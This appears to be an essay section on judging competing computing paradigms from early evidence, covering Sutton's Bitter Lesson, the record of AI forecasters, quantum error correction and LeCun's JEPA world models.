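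The ImageNet contest ruled out several of the usual reasons for dismissing a result. All entrants had the same training photographs and scoring rule, so sceptics could not attribute the neural network's win to an easier test. Nor could they say it had beaten a weak version of the older approach, because the losing entries came from specialists in hand-designed features who wanted to win. Jitendra Malik had also told Hinton beforehand what would persuade the sceptics, which made it awkward to ask for different evidence afterwards. Sceptics who wondered whether the network would help with other tasks could check on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark that vision researchers already used.

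Researchers had no such arrangement for TD-Gammon. Tesauro and his critics had tested their networks against different programs, so nobody could properly compare the results until his 1998 reply. Researchers also had no common set of games for testing whether the method worked outside backgammon, and they kept arguing from separate experiments in chess and Go.

A benchmark helps only if sceptics think it represents the problem they care about. Near-perfect scores on the MNIST digits did not impress vision researchers. Language researchers have plenty of benchmarks, but only about a third of the researchers in the 2022 survey thought text-only tests could measure understanding, so higher scores on such tests could not settle the dispute for the rest.

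ImageNet also came too late to shorten the first 26 years of the lag. A similar contest would have helped earlier, but vision researchers could not have held one in the 1980s, because Fei-Fei Li's group relied on the internet to find its millions of photographs and to recruit people to label them.

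## What early results tell a forecaster about competing paradigms

A paradigm is a general approach to computing or AI, with its own methods, machines and community. Anyone deciding today which laboratory to join or fund has to choose between paradigms before the deciding test. With backpropagation, that could have meant choosing 26 years before the test, based only on early results and other people's opinions of them.

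### How little a dismissal tells

Stories about vindicated toys tempt people to treat ridicule as a good sign. A simple calculation shows how weak a sign it is. Nobody has counted the forgotten failures, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that 5% of early results eventually matter, and that critics call 80% of those results toys, along with 70% of the rest. Among 1,000 results:

| | Matter | Don't matter | Chance of mattering |
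|---|---|---|---|
| Critics call it a toy | 40 | 665 | 5.7% |
| Critics don't | 10 | 285 | 3.4% |
| All results | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |

A dismissed result has a 5.7% chance of mattering, compared with 5% for a result picked at random. Critics dismissed four out of five of the results that mattered, and people remember those mistakes. But critics also dismissed nearly as large a share of the results that didn't matter.

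A feature is a useful sign that a result will matter only if it is much more common among results that matter than among the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 early results matter, and 60% of those 50 have some feature, compared with 10% of the other 950. Then 30 results that matter have the feature and so do 95 that don't, which gives a result with the feature a 24% chance of mattering. That is nearly five times the 5% chance for any result, but most results with the feature still don't matter. A forecaster who ignored every result without the feature would also miss 20 of the 50 that matter.

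Combining signs helps less than it would if they were independent, because promising features tend to occur together. The odds that a result matters start at 1 to 19. The first sign multiplies them by the ratio of its two rates, here 60/10 = 6, which raises them to 6 to 19, a 24% chance. An independent second sign of the same quality would raise them to 36 to 19, a 65% chance. But suppose that, among results with the first sign, the second appears in 90% of those that matter and 60% of those that don't. It then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the chance rises from 24% to 32%.

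### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known rule for picking winners comes from the computer scientist who published the temporal-difference algorithm TD(λ) in 1988. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods which exploit computing power win in the long run "by a large margin". He described a pattern that he saw repeated over 70 years:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program.
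2. This always helps at first, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. The gains level off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
4. Somebody else makes the breakthrough with search or learning and far more computation.

Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computation. Researchers usually treat their computing power as fixed, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to improve a program. But if the price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computation after a decade.

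Sutton's examples are chess, Go, vision and speech recognition. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while others relied on statistics and much more computation. By his account the statistical methods won, and over the following decades they came to dominate natural language processing.

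Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson" a month after GPT-2 appeared. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he doubted that language models were a clear example of its rule, though their later success looks like strong support for it. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also absorb as much human knowledge from text as they can, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If even Sutton is unsure whether his rule favours language models, other people will struggle to apply it to newer methods.

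Six days after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successes still depended on a great deal of human ingenuity, which had moved to other parts of the work. For example, people had designed the structure of convolutional networks and assembled the labelled data. He also wanted the total cost of a method to count, including its energy use. The economist Brad DeLong accepts that scale has kept winning, but asks in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue.

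The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. This adherence shows what vision researchers came to prefer, which is weaker evidence for the principles than a comparison of results. The article also cites such a comparison from reinforcement learning, in which general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than techniques designed for the field.

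Sutton chose fields where computation had won, so his list, like a list of vindicated toys, leaves out the failures. Japan's Fifth Generation planners, for example, also expected progress from a general method and much faster machines. Sutton could answer that the project followed only half of his lesson, because people still had to write the facts by hand. Deep Blue fits the lesson less neatly than he suggests, because part of its improvement in 1997 probably came from better chess knowledge.

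A forecaster also can't use the lesson to predict when one approach will overtake another. Hand-designed features beat neural networks in most of computer vision until 2012, so anyone making five-year forecasts in the 1990s would have done well to predict that hand-designed features would stay ahead.

### Four signs and where they would have misled

Sutton's essay suggests two signs of a promising method. It keeps improving with more computation, and it needs less and less hand-built knowledge. The earlier cases suggest two more, that the method works on unlike tasks and that independent groups can repeat the result. The ImageNet network had all four by 2014, but by then nobody needed a forecast. Each sign would have misled somebody earlier:

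| Sign | Too hopeful about | Too gloomy about |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gains with more computation | Exhaustive chess search | Backpropagation in the 1980s |
| Transfer to unlike tasks | Expert systems | TD-Gammon in the 1990s |
| Independent replication | Exhaustive chess search | GPT-3 |
| Falling need for hand-built knowledge | The perceptron | TD-Gammon's strongest versions |

Steady gains are more informative than a single impressive score, and the scaling law for language models is the best example. The gains also have to be on the task people care about. Chess programs became stronger with every faster computer, but their exhaustive search could not master Go. Backpropagation would have failed this test in the 1980s because of its poor results on parity problems.

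**Transfer** to new tasks can mislead a forecaster if each task needs a lot of fresh work. Expert systems, which used hand-written rules to do a specialist's job, became popular in the 1980s. According to a textbook quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts, a system called R1 helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Few methods have spread to so many jobs so quickly, but somebody had to write new rules for each one. A forecaster should therefore compare how much human work the first and tenth tasks took.

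Independent replication shows that a result is real, mainly by ruling out mistakes and exaggeration. Showing that the result will lead to further advances is much harder. Replication is also a poor test when experiments are very expensive. Few laboratories could afford to train a model the size of GPT-3 in 2020, so a lack of replications was little evidence against the result.

**Hand-built knowledge** was almost absent from the perceptron and from Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing program, and neither went far. TD-Gammon needed hand-designed features to reach champion level. A forecaster learns more from how the amount of hand-built knowledge changes between versions than from the amount in any one version. DeepMind removed the human games from AlphaGo to make AlphaGo Zero, and then removed the rules to make MuZero, without losing strength.

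Transfer with little extra work is probably the most useful of the four signs, because a method can't easily achieve it by exploiting one convenient task. But anyone can find signs that fit cases whose outcomes they already know. Nine cases are also far too few to estimate how often each sign occurs, so the 60% and 10% in the calculation are guesses.

### How well forecasters have done

Early forecasters were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for a machine that surpassed people to about 1994.

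People have exaggerated how optimistic early AI researchers were. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but as Muehlhauser points out, he also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as saying that a machine would match an average person in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

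Recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated AI's scores on MATH, a test of contest-style mathematics problems. Superforecasters gave the result a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%. Both groups were even more surprised by AI's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

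Later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute show the same error. In late 2025, experts forecast progress on hard programming problems, and a model exceeded their forecast soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026, the institute asked about time horizons, which the research organisation METR uses to compare models. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that a model succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that a model almost reached the forecast for December before the survey closed in May.

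People who expect rapid AI progress have overestimated some measures of it and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 respondents to an online survey, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were nearly right on several benchmarks, too high on SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing real software problems) and far too low on revenue.

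| Forecaster and date | Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | By 1967 | 1997 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Epoch AI's respondents | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Epoch AI's respondents | Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
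| Experts, late 2025 | Hard programming problems, best score in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. A score of 33% therefore meant five solved, while a forecast of 14% meant about two.

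"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, is an example of a forecast that was too fast. It describes AI automating its own research and becoming far more capable than people during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

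Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from its decision to stop counting some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also named some clear misses, such as its prediction that the Chinese government would combine the country's AI projects.

The AI 2027 scenario never quite matched its authors' best guess. One of them, Eli Lifland, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. Both men deserve credit for making predictions precise enough to grade.

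A forecast can also get the date wrong and still be nearly correct. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post that grades named people's forecasts, marks this one as false. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. If the proof survives review, McLau was off by less than a year, while most people who dismissed the idea probably expected a much longer wait.

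Simple forecasting methods do surprisingly well. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat either a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend. People who extended the trend in Go programs' strength before 2016 also did well.

But a forecaster can pick the wrong trend. Ajeya Cotra based a detailed 2020 forecast on the computation that human-level AI might need. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computation but assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% growth gives a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% gives a 243-fold one. Her figure came mainly from measurements of how much less computation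 researchers needed to reproduce the 2012 ImageNet network, a task that had become easy and left less room for improvement.

Most of these forecasts concern methods that already had a trend, so they provide almost no evidence about anyone's ability to choose between paradigms, where the newer method may have only two or three data points. The 2022 forecasters also overestimated climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. This result covers a handful of questions in one field, but it is a reason for caution about any paradigm that depends on building new physical equipment.

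### Quantum computing: falling errors, few uses so far

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of both. For some problems, such as factorising a large number, a quantum algorithm would need far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. In 2001 researchers at IBM used seven qubits to factorise 15, as much a toy problem as the exclusive-or.

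The objection to larger quantum computers is that qubits are so sensitive to heat, vibration and stray fields that errors ruin any long calculation. Error correction is the proposed answer, and ordinary bits can illustrate the principle. A computer can store a 0 as 000 and take a majority vote when reading it. If each bit flips independently with probability *p*, the vote is wrong with probability 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>. This redundancy lowers the error rate from 1% to about 0.03% when *p* is 1%, but raises it from 60% to about 65% when *p* is 60%.

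Nobody can copy an unknown qubit, so quantum codes spread the information of one "logical" qubit over several physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks groups of physical qubits for consistency without reading the stored information. These checks also cause errors, so adding more physical qubits helps only if their error rate is already below a very low level, called the threshold.

By late 2026 two companies had machines well past it. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports that Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine, Helios, made about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking, while Google's Willow chip had made about 772 in comparable tests. Helios stores its qubits in electrically charged barium atoms, which sometimes slip out of the two energy states that represent 0 and 1. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) explains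 that one such leak can cause a cascade of faults. The team used lasers to push the atoms back into those states, which cut leakage by a factor of 6.5 after three cycles.

The way the error rate changes with code size is more important than the record. The researchers tested codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, and the error rate fell by a factor of about 12 at each step. A code of distance *d* can correct any (*d* − 1)/2 errors, and this type needs (3*d*<sup>2</sup> + 1)/4 physical qubits, or 7, 19 and 37 for these distances. According to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion.

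Six more steps would cut the error rate from five in a million to 1.7 in a trillion, and a seventh would take it well below one in a trillion. The sixth and seventh steps correspond to distances of 19 and 21, which need 271 and 331 physical qubits per logical qubit, so 100 logical qubits would need roughly 27,000 to 33,000. Even if each step cut the error rate only sixfold, nine steps and about 47,000 physical qubits would be enough.

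Quantinuum has measured only two of these steps, however, and the error rate may stop falling. Google's team saw this happen in 2024 with a simpler code at much larger distances. Rare bursts of errors, about one an hour, affected many qubits together, and adding more qubits did not remove the bursts.

The record is also for memory, and a useful computer must calculate as well as store information. Helios made about seven errors per 100,000 simple operations between two logical qubits. At the largest code size, each logical qubit takes 37 physical qubits, so the machine has room for only two logical qubits, while known useful applications need about 100. A month before the record, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) described a code that needs ten physical qubits per logical qubit. Doubling its distance from 3 to 6 cut the error rate by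 a factor of 4.52, so it uses fewer qubits than the 37-qubit code but suppresses errors less strongly.

IBM has gone further with calculation, announcing in July 2026 that it had run one on 70 logical qubits with 2,415 operations between pairs of them (IBM, 2026). In November 2024, two other companies had set a record by linking 24 logical qubits (Live Science, *New quantum computing milestone smashes entanglement world record*). IBM's machine took about 15 minutes on a task that the company says would take leading methods on ordinary computers infeasibly long. But the task was to produce samples from a complicated probability distribution, which the researchers chose because it is hard to imitate. Later work can also undermine such claims. In 2019 Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a similar task, and three years later other researchers did it in about 15 hours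 on ordinary graphics chips.

Quantum computing does well on steady gains, since errors fall as machines use more qubits. It also has some independent support, because Google and Quantinuum passed the threshold with completely different hardware. But both companies have a lot to gain from good news, and quotes from outside scientists in their press releases can't replace outside tests. Quantum computing is weakest on transfer, because mathematicians have found large quantum speed-ups for only a few kinds of problem, and each new one needs its own cleverly designed algorithm.

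The most useful way to choose a test is to ask how likely its result would be if the paradigm were going to fail. Suppose someone gives quantum computers a 50% chance of becoming widely useful (the figures here are again invented). Errors might have a 90% chance of continuing to fall up to distance 11 if the paradigm will succeed, and a 45% chance if it won't. Seeing them fall that far should then raise the estimate to 67%. If a quantum computer predicts a chemical property that ordinary computers can't calculate, and a laboratory then confirms it, the corresponding chances might be 30% and 3%, and the estimate should rise to 91%.

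Quantinuum expects to have Apollo, a fully error-corrected machine, by 2029 (Quantinuum, 2026). Confidence should fall if error rates level off at larger code distances, if logical operations remain much less reliable than memory, or if ordinary computers keep catching up on the tasks chosen to show an advantage. If Apollo arrived on time but no customers had a suitable problem for it, it would resemble the Fifth Generation machines.

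### World models: large investments, little published evidence

A world model is a program that predicts how a situation will change, including what will happen if someone acts on it. MuZero learned one for board games. Yann LeCun wants to train one for the physical world on video and other sensor data. In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

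One way to build a world model is to predict every point of the next video image. LeCun thinks this wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. His alternative, which he introduced in 2022, is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA):

1. One network, the encoder, turns the current scene into a list of numbers.
2. Another network, the predictor, takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the numbers for the next scene.
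3. The encoder processes what really happened next.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the prediction closer to the actual numbers.

Suppose the encoder has learned to represent a rolling ball by its position and speed, say (3, 1). The predictor gives (4, 1) for the next moment, but the encoder represents the actual next scene as (4.2, 1), so training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference of 0.2. The numbers need not describe the leaves behind the ball. However, the networks could also eliminate the error by giving every scene the same numbers, which would make the predictions useless. Designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

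A robot can plan by using the predictor to predict the results of many sequences of actions, then starting the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is promising evidence of transfer with little extra training, but the tasks were short and simple, and the robot received a picture of each goal.

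LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that the company had no product and no research results of its own. Investors took the idea seriously, but funding, like ridicule, is weak evidence of whether a method will work. Alexandre LeBrun, the company's chief executive, jokingly predicted in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to attract investors.

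The published results since V-JEPA 2 are modest. VL-JEPA, a model of images and language from December 2025, has 1.6 billion parameters and reportedly matches the best 2-billion-parameter models at visual understanding. It needs 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which makes it usefully more efficient but doesn't give it a new ability. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (June 2026) described new preprints from LeCun's circle as supporting JEPA's choice of what to predict, while showing that current models are still brittle.

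Outsiders can't easily check more than this. AMI Labs said at its launch that it would prioritise releasing its code, but by September TechCrunch was reporting that world-model companies kept a lot of secrets, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Some researchers are also leaving language models for this work. One of them, Louis Castricato, said in AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that after eight years he felt he was hitting a dead end. His experience may be a good reason to change fields, but it is weak evidence about which field will succeed.

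World models learn from raw video with very little hand-built knowledge. That is their strongest sign of promise, but the same sign misled people about the perceptron. They show some transfer but little independent replication, and nobody has published a curve for physical tasks comparable to the scaling law for language. LeCun's forecasting record is mixed. He was right about neural networks when most vision researchers were wrong, but language models have since learned from text at least one thing he said they never would.

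LeCun has given no definite date for his company's first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Once it exists, an independent laboratory could run a fair comparison by giving a JEPA system and a system built on a language model the same robots and the same amount of practice. It could then test how well each clears tables in homes that neither had seen.

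Confidence in JEPA should rise considerably if it wins by a wide margin and its lead grows with more video and computation. Confidence should fall if the other system matches it, or if JEPA's results stop improving as researchers make the models larger. A mixed system might also win, such as a language model with a JEPA-style predictor added. In that case, LeCun would be right that robots need a world model but wrong that language models are a dead end.
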